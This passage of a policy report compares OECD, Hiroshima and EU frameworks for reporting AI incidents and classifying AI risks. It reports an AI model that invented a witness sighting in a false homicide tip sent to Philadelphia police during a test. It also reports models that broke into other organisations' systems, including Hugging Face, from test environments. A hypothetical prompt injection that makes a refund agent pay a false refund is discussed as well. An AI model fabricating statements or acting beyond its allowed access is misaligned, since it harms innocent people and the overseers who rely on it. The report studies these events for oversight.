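An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm. It is usually easy to tell a hazard from an incident by checking whether the harm has happened. It is much harder to tell a hazard from an event of no interest, because people can disagree for a long time about what is plausible.

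The EU code focuses on serious incidents, a term it takes from the AI Act. Article 3 of the Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition depends heavily on the word "serious", and lawyers at Latham & Watkins list the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves unanswered. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers a different duty, which Article 73 of the Act sets for high-risk AI systems, and does not address model providers' duty under Article 55.

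Perset and colleagues arrived at the fields of the OECD framework by collecting 88 candidates from four existing resources, including a public database of AI incidents and the OECD's own portal on product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 more, making 29. Only seven are mandatory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system is related to it
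- information about the person submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity, on a scale from hazard to disaster
- the type of harm

The date, the country, the name and version of the system, and the organisation that developed or deployed it are all optional. A report can therefore be complete without its subject or its date, two of the six parts of a checkable statement. These fields are probably optional because anyone can submit a report. A job applicant who suspects that software rejected her unfairly may not know whose software it was, and she couldn't submit a report if the name were required. The compulsory supporting material partly makes up for the missing details by giving an investigator somewhere to start. An authority that adopts the framework may also make more fields mandatory, and it would have good reason to do so for reports from developers, who know which model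 they were running and when.

The EU code's list is shorter and stricter. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that have signed up report nine items to the AI Office, and to national authorities where relevant. The first seven go into an initial report:

1. when the incident started and ended
2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events
4. the model involved
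5. the material available on the model's involvement
6. the company's response
7. anything it recommends that the authorities do

The other two are a root cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident, and any related patterns, such as data on near misses. A company that lacks some of this information must record the gap in its report, so the AI Office can at least see what is missing. By contrast, respondents to the Hiroshima questionnaire can simply omit information.

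The deadline for the initial report depends on the kind of harm. The clock starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
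| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The same deadlines apply when a company only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the incident. The company updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submits a final report with all nine items within 60 days. The deadline is shorter for a hacked network than for a death because a breach can spread while officials wait to hear about it.

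Companies also have to keep the relevant documents for at least five years. The code's drafters explain that the information behind an incident is often scattered and may have been lost or overwritten by the time anyone notices the problem, so companies need to track it beforehand. To make reporting less frightening, the drafters also state that it is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal, in its explainer *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, compares this assurance to the rules on reporting data breaches and doubts that it will always hold in practice.

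### The false police tip of July 2026

A recent event shows how these definitions work on a case they were probably not written for. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

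Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and did not forward it to the police. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September (Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive*, 2026) and told the police on 7 October (CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). Two days later, it described the event in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

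Under the OECD's definitions, the tip was probably a hazard. No one was hurt and no investigation went astray, so it is hard to identify any of the four harms, unless distress to the victim's family counts as harm to a "community". But the tip could plausibly have led to harm, because if it had reached a detective, the police might have wasted time on it or questioned an innocent person. Anyone could therefore have reported it to the OECD as a hazard, and Anthropic could have filled in all seven mandatory fields without much trouble. However, the OECD framework by itself does not require anyone to report, and it sets no deadline.

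Anthropic has signed the EU code, but the code would almost certainly not have required a report either. Its safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", and Haiku 4.5 may fall outside it because Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line of models. Even if the model is covered, the tip caused no deaths, disrupted no infrastructure and involved no break-in, since the form was open to the public. The tip also named nobody, which weakens the best argument for a report, that a false accusation threatens someone's fundamental rights, and an event in Philadelphia is unlikely to breach an obligation under EU law. At most it was a near miss, which the code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Companies report near misses only as background to a serious incident. Article 73 does not apply either, because an in-house browsing test is not a high-risk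 system as the Act defines it.

Under the Hiroshima framework, the OECD encourages organisations to update their reports once a year and asks about their procedures. A company could describe those procedures accurately without mentioning the tip.

If the AI Office had nevertheless treated the tip as a breach of fundamental rights, Anthropic would have had 15 days from learning of it on 28 September, until 13 October. Its public account came out on 9 October. The Philadelphia police understandably called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", but most of that delay would not have counted towards the deadline. The police heard about the tip 81 days after the model sent it, and for 72 of those days Anthropic did not know about it. A deadline that runs from awareness gives a company no reason to look harder for incidents, since a company that rarely checks its logs will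 rarely miss the deadline. To address this, the code has companies look for incidents in police reports, the media and elsewhere, but it does not specify how often.

A more serious set of events shows the same weakness. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models were taking part in hacking tests and had been told they had no internet connection, but a configuration error had given them one. These cases are much closer to the code's five-day class, although the code does not define a "serious" breach. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a case from January 2026, which the company found only in August. A five-day deadline running from awareness would have started about seven months after the event. A requirement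 to review logs within a stated number of days would be easier to audit, because an auditor can date a log review more easily than the moment a company became aware of a breach.

Anthropic published its account of the tip voluntarily, and parts of it were auditable in the sense defined above. The company withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request. But once the police knew what to look for, they found the submission in their own records and could confirm what had happened to it. Anthropic's wider judgement, that the cases in its report had "minimal real-world impact", is harder to check, because Anthropic gives no threshold for "minimal" and readers cannot contact the unnamed organisations.

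The tip did little damage, but it revealed a gap in Anthropic's instructions and another in its monitoring before either led to something worse. A scheme that waits for serious harm will miss most events of this kind. Other industries deliberately collect reports of them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries and treats how far a risk has materialised as one of seven choices that a scheme's designers must make. It considers near misses alongside mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. A scheme could require reports above a threshold of harm and invite them below it. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, favour a similar mixture of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting.

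### Do precise categories do more harm than good?

There are reasonable arguments for leaving categories vague. People who have to fill in precise fields tend to focus on what those fields measure. A developer that must report its model's score on 50 known software flaws will make sure the model does well on those 50, and may neglect others. Precise fields also become outdated. Within a year the 50 flaws may be too easy to be informative, while the form has no questions about dangers that have emerged since.

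Anthropic's instructions to Claude are a small example of how precise lists fail. According to Bot Mutiny, they barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying anything or sending anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

Apparently in response to this objection, the EU's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) leaves out key performance indicators, meaning set measures of how well a company is doing, and says none should be expected in the final text. Instead, it makes the commitments on reporting more precise.

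One way to keep reporting categories auditable as AI changes is to separate the fields that last from those that need regular updating. In ten years, an auditor will still want to know which model a statement is about, what the company did, when, who was responsible, what test it applied, what the result was and where the evidence is. Those fields can stay fixed, while experts regularly update a separate list of dangers, tests and pass marks. Dixon and Frase propose a standard set of components for mandatory incident reports that would also inform voluntary ones, and the OECD framework already combines a small set of mandatory fields with 22 optional ones. The chairs of the group that drafted the EU code's safety chapter likewise recommended reviewing the whole code at regular intervals, such as every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases.

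Keeping a core of fixed fields and updating the rest deals with ageing fairly well, provided that someone is responsible for replacing old fields and does so. It also depends on choosing the right core. The OECD's seven mandatory fields would suit a report from a member of the public, but a developer's report with no model name or date would be of little use to an auditor, however often the other fields were updated.

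Box-ticking is harder to prevent, since companies can aim at this year's tests as easily as last year's. But vague categories do not prevent it either. A company could easily report that "we red-team our models as appropriate," and an auditor could not show that the statement was false.

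## Reports about an organisation and reports about a model

A report about AI can describe an organisation, a model or a deployed system. A deployed system is a model in use, together with the instructions, software tools, data and controls around it. The thing a report describes is its unit of reporting, and the same question can have a different answer for each unit.

In the earlier example of an insurer's claims tool built on a laboratory's model, a customer might want to know how the companies involved protect personal data. The answers below are invented.

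| Unit | A possible answer | What an auditor would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation (the laboratory) | "Our privacy team reviews every release." | Staff records and the team's reviews |
| Model | "Version 3.1 repeated 4 of the 1,000 fake personal records we had planted in its training data." | The planted records and the test transcripts |
| System (the claims tool) | "The tool can open a customer's file only while it is handling that customer's claim." | Access settings and logs |

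A good answer about one unit is weak evidence about the others. A well-staffed privacy team can approve a bad release, and a model that never repeats its training data can still reveal one customer's file to another if the tool gives it access to both.

Even specialist test reports can leave it unclear exactly what system was tested. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, on a scale from 0 to 2, for how fully they described the testing. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the testers had evaluated but only 0.35 on the testers' access and resources. Only some gave details of the scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. A model can often do more with good scaffolding, so a test result reported without this detail is hard to apply to any particular product.

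### One report per company or one per model

Each Hiroshima report covers a whole organisation. Microsoft and Anthropic, for instance, each filed a single report in 2025 covering all their models. This works well for questions such as who can stop a release, because the answer is probably the same for every model a company makes. It also lets deployers take part, although they have no model of their own to report on. But it works badly for test results, because a developer that tests its largest model for three months and a smaller one for an afternoon can describe only the longer testing without saying anything false.

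Reporting under the EU code mostly covers particular models, and most of it goes to the AI Office. OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, a September 2026 article, contrasts this with the Hiroshima framework, which is voluntary and public.

The EU code also defines what counts as one model, since developers release many versions. In the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any that are in wide use. A company therefore can't report only on the safeguarded version that its customers see. The chapter does not cover systems as such, but signatories should still consider the software and computing power that others will foreseeably combine with the model.

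### The EU code's three main documents

Any company that signs the transparency chapter commits to keeping the information in the Model Documentation Form. The safety and security framework and the model report apply only to companies whose models pose "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

| | Model Documentation Form | Safety and security framework | Model report |
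|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One version of a model | The company's way of managing risk across its models | Usually one model |
| Who sees it | Companies that build on the model, without having to ask; the AI Office and national authorities on request | The AI Office, unredacted, within five business days of the company approving it | The AI Office, by the time the model goes on the market |
| When the company updates it | Whenever relevant facts change | After a review, at least every 12 months | When its case for release weakens; for its most capable models, usually every six months as well |

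The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* is a data sheet that covers a model's technical properties, training, energy consumption and intended use, among other things, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*. Crosses beside each item show whether it is for the AI Office, for national authorities or for "downstream providers", the companies that build AI systems on the model. The AI Office must give a legal basis and a purpose when it requests an item, and national authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. Signatories keep old versions for ten years, according to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*. An auditor can therefore reconstruct what a company told its customers about a model at the time of an incident. The public has no right to see the form, although the Act separately requires every provider to publish a summary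 of its training content.

The safety and security framework is about the organisation, so the contrast with Hiroshima is not complete. In it, a company describes and justifies:

- the points during development at which it runs extra, lighter tests
- the criteria by which it decides that a risk is acceptable, including its risk tiers
- the safeguards it would need at each tier
- when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far

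The framework also sets out who is responsible for managing risk, and whether governments or other outsiders have a say in the company's decisions. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. In its regular reviews, it records any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them. Every update includes a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows what such a document might look like for an imaginary developer.

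In the model report, the company must explain in detail why the risks of releasing a particular model are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also supply all test results relevant to the risks, explain how it ran and scored the tests, describe its safeguards and their limitations, and outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, it may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must promptly submit an interim version containing the justification. If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines the justification, it must redo the assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

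Companies must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random sampling prevents a company that follows the rules from choosing the most flattering examples. But if a model does something worrying in one transcript out of ten, five random samples will miss it 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). The AI Office would need 29 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. It can ask for more samples, and probably should for any test that matters.

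### From Commitment 8 to a name on an organisation chart

Version 2.0 of the Hiroshima framework has a question about who can approve a release, but organisations can describe almost any arrangement in reply. Commitment 8 of the EU code covers the same subject and has signatories define responsibilities for managing systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation".

Commitment 8 has three measures. Measure 8.1 divides the work into four responsibilities, and a company is presumed to comply if it allocates them as follows, where appropriate for the risks:

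- **Oversight** goes to a specific committee of the board, or to another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** goes to the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research, who pass parts of it down to their managers.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research, product development or similar work.
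- **Assurance**, which means telling the board whether the whole arrangement is adequate, goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, with an audit team behind them.

An auditor can check most of this against board minutes and job descriptions. If she finds that the head of research also monitors research risk, the company cannot rely on the presumption and has to argue that its own arrangement is good enough. Small companies can use simpler arrangements, such as giving oversight to one board member.

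The other two measures are looser. Measure 8.2 requires management to ensure that the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power, but it sets no minimum amounts. Measure 8.3 is about a healthy risk culture. Its suggested indicators include anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and a company could choose whether to publish the results.

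The drafters also defined some of their vaguer words. The glossary ties "appropriate" to what is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whereas the Hiroshima code doesn't define "as appropriate". The glossary definition is still open to dispute. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret Commitment 8. It concentrates on measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification, and includes a detailed checklist for companies. So companies needed help applying even the most specific of the three measures. But a signatory and an auditor who disagree can at least refer to the same checklist, while Hiroshima respondents and their readers have no such checklist.

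### Who has signed, and what the AI Office can enforce

The 21 full signatories on the European Commission's list include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

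The 21 companies that signed do not necessarily all send model reports to Brussels, because a company may sign the safety chapter without having a model with systemic risk. The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have such models, but warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover hundreds of models unless the Commission updated it.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and have a model taken off the EU market. A provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information, Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out how providers must give the Commission technical access to their models and how the Commission chooses independent experts, according to Future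 of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler's firm, which represents model providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office apparently hopes to keep cooperating, since a Commission official quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* spoke of a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

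It is unclear whether the office has enough staff to read model reports, which can run to hundreds of test results. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The safety chapter's drafters had recommended 100 for the office's safety unit alone. The think tank Pour Demain called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, in a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

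The EU changed the Act's timetable in 2026, but not for these models. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software used in hiring, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission's page on the code still has the three chapters from July 2025. Because of the delay, the EU now enforces its duties on model developers well before many of its duties on the companies that build and use high-risk systems.

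### An agent built on another company's model

Imagine a small firm that sells an AI agent to online shops to handle customer complaints. The agent reads the messages, looks up orders and pays refunds. It runs on a large AI laboratory's model, which the firm accesses over the internet and cannot inspect.

| Fact | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Which accounts the agent can open, and how much it can refund without a person's approval | The firm |
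| The log of what the agent did | The firm |
| How the agent performs in tests on realistic complaints | The firm, if it runs them |
| What data the model trained on | The laboratory, which publishes a summary |
| What the model can do with its safeguards removed | The laboratory and any outside testers it admits |
| How the laboratory has altered the model since last month | The laboratory, which must pass on relevant changes if it has signed the EU code |
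| Whether the same fault has appeared in other firms' agents | The laboratory, in part |

The firm can make a strong statement about its own controls, such as "The agent cannot refund more than €50 without an employee's approval." This claim is auditable, and if the firm's own payment software enforces the limit, it remains true whichever model the agent runs on. If the limit is only an instruction to the model, the claim is true only if the model follows it.

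Some facts depend on both the model and the organisation using it. Suppose a customer hides an instruction in a complaint, telling the firm's agent to refund an order that never existed. Whether the agent complies depends on both how the laboratory trained the model and how the firm built the agent. The firm can test this and report, for example, that the agent obeyed 6 of 200 hidden instructions while running on version 3.1 of the model. It probably can't explain why, because the laboratory may not let customers see the model's reasoning. When the laboratory replaces version 3.1, the result is out of date, even if the firm has changed nothing.

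The laboratory, by contrast, can test its model thoroughly but may not know that a small firm has connected it to a payment system. Under the EU code, it documents how others build its model into their systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware", and explains its assumptions about such uses in the model report. The AI Office may therefore receive the laboratory's assumptions about this agent and nothing from the firm, which has no duties under the safety chapter because it is not a model provider. Under version 2.0 of the Hiroshima framework, the firm can at least report its controls on the agent. A reader could piece together a good deal from the model report and the firm's report, but only the AI Office would have both.

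An honest report from the firm would name the model and its version, give the dates and results of any tests the firm ran, and attribute claims about the underlying model to the laboratory. The firm will be tempted to copy the laboratory's assurances into its own report, where they would look like the firm's independent findings. If the laboratory has not supplied the documentation it owes, the firm can complain to the AI Office through a dedicated channel, described in EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

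### Telling the public or telling a regulator

Companies have some good reasons to report in confidence. The transcript of a test in which a model nearly explained how to make a pathogen could help someone make one. A detailed account of how a company guards its models would help someone steal them. Few companies would publish their plans for the next six months or a list of the occasions on which they broke their own safety rules, but the AI Office is entitled to both. If it had to publish everything it received, companies would presumably write reports more like the Hiroshima ones.

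But a confidential report filed in Brussels doesn't help a hospital in Brazil choose between two models. The small firm with the refund agent gets only the items in the documentation form that are meant for it. If the AI Office accepts a weak justification for a release, no one outside will be able to object. Outsiders can also check a published account against their own records, as the Philadelphia police did with the false tip.

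Confidential channels also depend on companies using them promptly. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (2026) that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, had complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. Outsiders cannot easily check his claim, since any report OpenAI had filed would have been confidential.

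As a compromise, the EU code requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, leaving out whatever would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They have to do this only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the company makes the first judgement about what is necessary. Staufer and colleagues point to redaction as a simple and well-established alternative. Unlike a summary, a redacted report shows readers where something is missing and roughly how much.

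Many of the details that make a statement checkable are not sensitive. A developer could publish which version of the model it tested, when it ran the tests, what rule it applied, whether the model passed and who approved the release, and send the transcripts and methods only to the AI Office. Customers and researchers would then have a specific claim to rely on or dispute, even without seeing the evidence. They would still need some assurance that the public account matched the confidential one. The AI Office has the documents to compare the two, but the code's provision on summaries does not require it to.

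## How risks are classified

Whether a company reports to the public or to a regulator, it has to decide which dangers to describe and how serious each must become before it acts. "Risk classification" can mean naming risk domains, which are kinds of harm such as cyberattack or loss of control. It can also mean ranking severity within a domain in tiers, such as low, medium and high, or setting the threshold for each tier, such as a score on a test. A company can list many domains without defining any tiers, or define tiers with thresholds so vague that two auditors would put the same model in different tiers.

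### Three lists of risks

The Hiroshima code lists seven kinds of risk, from weapons and hacking to bias and chain reactions, which companies commit to consider "as appropriate". The EU code names four that a signatory must assess for every model with systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The signatory must also look for other systemic risks that its model could pose. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that researchers keep updating, has 24 risks. Its compilers drew them from 74 existing frameworks, according to *Unmitigated?*

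The lists differ in length partly because they group the same risks differently. The MIT list puts weapons and cyberattacks under one heading, while both codes list them separately. But the MIT list has separate headings for discrimination and for systems that work less well for some groups, two risks that would probably share a heading in the Hiroshima code.

The MIT list also mixes harms with their causes. "Competitive dynamics" means that developers race each other at the expense of safety, and "governance failure" means that rules cannot keep up with the technology. No one can test a model for either, so these headings are more useful to a researcher or a government than to a company's testing team. Some headings also overlap. If a customer tricks the online shop's AI agent from the earlier example into paying a false refund, the event falls under the separate headings for fraud, security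 weaknesses and lack of robustness.

The EU's list is the shortest and the only one backed by legal duties. It leaves out discrimination and privacy because the safety chapter covers only large-scale dangers from the most capable models. It therefore probably covers few of the harms that a hospital's or bank's own systems are most likely to cause.

### Which risks the largest companies acknowledge

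*Unmitigated?* used the MIT list to study what large companies disclose. The researchers selected the world's 100 largest companies by stock-market value on 15 December 2025 and 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They searched the companies' websites and had an AI agent look for more documents. In June 2026, they emailed the 178 companies for which they had contact details to ask for corrections, and 16 replied.

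The final set contained 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model marked the passages that acknowledged any of the 24 risks, and people reviewed every company's result for every risk. The researchers counted any statement that recognised a risk as real or relevant, even if the company described no response to it.

Even by this generous standard, 32 of the largest 100 companies acknowledged no AI risks, and the average across all 100 was 2.9 risks out of 24. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62 per cent acknowledged none, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 54 to 70.

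The table gives the results for these 100 companies. Its middle columns show rough matches with the risks the two codes name, and a dash means that a code has no close equivalent.

| Risk in the MIT list | Hiroshima code | EU code | Largest 100 companies that acknowledge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Yes | – | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | 35% |
| Fraud and scams | – | – | 29% |
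| Loss of privacy | Yes | – | 26% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | – | – | 25% |
| Lack of transparency and interpretability | – | – | 19% |
| Lack of capability and robustness | In part | – | 18% |
| False information | – | – | 16% |
| Environmental harm | – | – | 16% |
| AI security vulnerabilities | – | – | 15% |
| Disinformation and influence | Yes | In part | 12% |
| Toxic content | – | – | 9% |
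| Governance failure | – | – | 7% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | – | – | 6% |
| Unequal performance | In part | – | 4% |
| Loss of human agency | – | – | 4% |
| Dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes | 4% |
| Inequality and unemployment | – | – | 3% |
| AI misalignment | – | Yes | 2% |
| Multi-agent risks | In part | – | 1% |
| Competitive dynamics | – | – | 0% |
| Loss of consensus reality | – | – | 0% |
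| Power centralisation | – | – | 0% |
| AI welfare | – | – | 0% |

The researchers compared these results with a separate survey in which 272 AI risk experts rated the same risks over three rounds. The experts expected the most severe harms by 2030 to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. Three of those five are at or near the bottom of the table. Across the list, the correlation between severity and acknowledgement was −0.16 (confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28). The data show no clear relationship, but there were too few risks to rule out a moderate one.

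Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk when experts rated their sector as more vulnerable to it. The chance rose by 7.4 percentage points for each extra point on the experts' five-point scale. But even when the experts considered a sector "extremely vulnerable" to a risk, companies failed to acknowledge it 77 per cent of the time.

Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged the most risks, an average of 8.1. Of the 13 such developers in the top 100, 11 (85 per cent) acknowledged discrimination, but only two (15 per cent) acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against the goals of their designers or users. One company more or less would shift each figure by about eight percentage points, much less than the 70-point gap between them. However, the sample includes only listed companies, such as Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, so it omits OpenAI and Anthropic, which have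 both published a good deal about misalignment. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the whole industry, though they describe the largest listed developers reasonably well.

Some of the low figures also depend on how the MIT compilers defined the categories. A company that warns about AI-assisted hacking may be counted only under weapons and cyberattacks, although its warning is close to "dangerous capabilities", which includes the ability to mount cyberattacks. The zero for power centralisation is easier to explain, since few companies would describe their own dominance as a danger. The researchers note that when companies choose which risks to report, they tend to pick those that threaten their own finances and neglect those that fall on the public.

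A company may manage a risk well without mentioning it. The study measures what outsiders can see, which is nothing for a third of the world's largest companies.

### Which measure answers which risk

The researchers had also planned to match each safeguard that a company reported to the risk it addressed, but they gave up because the companies rarely supplied enough detail to do so. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one safeguard.

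This experience led them to criticise version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire for not asking organisations which risks they face or which measures address which risks. It would be more accurate to say that the questionnaire does not require organisations to name the risks they face, because follow-up 1A invites optional examples.

The OECD could borrow a stricter rule from ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI work. An organisation that follows the standard must list all of its controls and justify in writing why it has included or excluded each one. The same rule would work for risks. An insurer could write that weapons development is not relevant to its claims tool because the tool answers questions only about policies, and that discrimination is relevant because the tool recommends whom to pay. It would then name the safeguard against discrimination and the test that shows whether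 the safeguard works. An auditor could dispute either statement about relevance, which she cannot do when a company omits a risk without comment.

### Tolerance, indicator and safeguard

Once an organisation has named a risk, it still has to set a risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) expresses this tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm. A company cannot observe that probability directly, so it needs two measurable proxies. A risk indicator shows how dangerous the model is, and a control indicator shows how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own.

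Suppose an imaginary developer sets these figures:

1. **Tolerance.** The developer accepts at most a 0.1 per cent chance per year that its model contributes to a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion.
2. **Risk indicator.** The model attempts 50 hacking tasks. The developer's analysts estimate that a model that solves fewer than 10 stays within the tolerance without special safeguards. For a model that solves between 10 and 20, they put the yearly chance of such an attack at 2 per cent. The "high" tier therefore begins at 10.
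3. **Control indicator.** In the high tier, safeguards must cut the risk from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If the risk falls in proportion to the share of harmful requests that the safeguards block, they must block at least 95 per cent, because 2% × (1 − 0.95) = 0.1%.

The new model solves 14 tasks, and its safeguards block 90% of harmful requests. The remaining risk is 2% × 0.10 = 0.2%, twice the tolerance, so the developer withholds the model. If the developer improves the safeguards to block 98% of harmful requests, the risk falls to 0.04%, which leaves some margin for error.

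The 2 per cent is the least reliable number. Attacks of this kind are too rare, and models change too quickly, to estimate it from past cases. The proportional rule is also doubtful, since an attacker whose first request fails will try another. But because the developer wrote down its assumptions, a critic can say which one is wrong and recalculate. Without a stated tolerance, the developer would still have to decide what rate of blocking was good enough, but nobody outside would know how much risk it had accepted. It could also lower its standards later without anyone noticing.

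Real safety frameworks seldom contain such figures. Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 frameworks, and every company earned less than a quarter of the available marks for defining a risk tolerance. Thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Several companies judged risk partly by comparison with their competitors, which would let standards slip across the whole industry.

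*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. OpenAI's model Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a clear improvement, and OpenAI has other safeguards for requests that the model does not refuse. But the paper concludes only that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so a reader cannot work out whether 91.5 per cent is enough.

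### The tiers of four developers

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and the more serious Critical, in each of three domains: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. These thresholds apply to a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains.

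Because a danger must be measurable to get a tier, one that nobody yet knows how to measure gets none, however severe it might be. OpenAI keeps a second group of "research categories" for dangers that do not yet meet all five criteria. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists nuclear and radiological risks there, along with models that copy themselves or deliberately underperform in tests. OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework, through rules on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The EU code, which OpenAI has signed, requires signatories to assess every covered model for risks from nuclear weapons and harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore needs one classification for its own policy and another for the EU code.

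The other leading developers divided things up differently. The table compares the schemes as they stood in 2025.

| Developer | Domains with tiers | Tiers | What a cyber threshold depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High and Critical | For Critical, what the model can do without human help against well-protected systems |
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research | Numbered AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards | No formal threshold |
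| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; AI research | "Critical capability levels", one or two in most domains | How much extra harm attackers could do with the model's help |
| Microsoft | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattack; autonomy | Low, medium, high and critical | How much the model helps with highly disruptive attacks |

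The word "critical" appears in three of the four schemes and means something different in each. OpenAI uses it for the higher of two thresholds, and Microsoft for the highest of four risk levels. Google DeepMind uses it for any capability level that calls for extra protection, including the lowest. Anthropic instead uses numbers, which refer to the protections a model needs, so a higher number can mean a better-guarded model as well as a more dangerous one.

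These documents also change often. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now relies more on regular risk reports. OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). If a report gives a model's tier but not the version of the scheme, readers may be unable to interpret it a year later.

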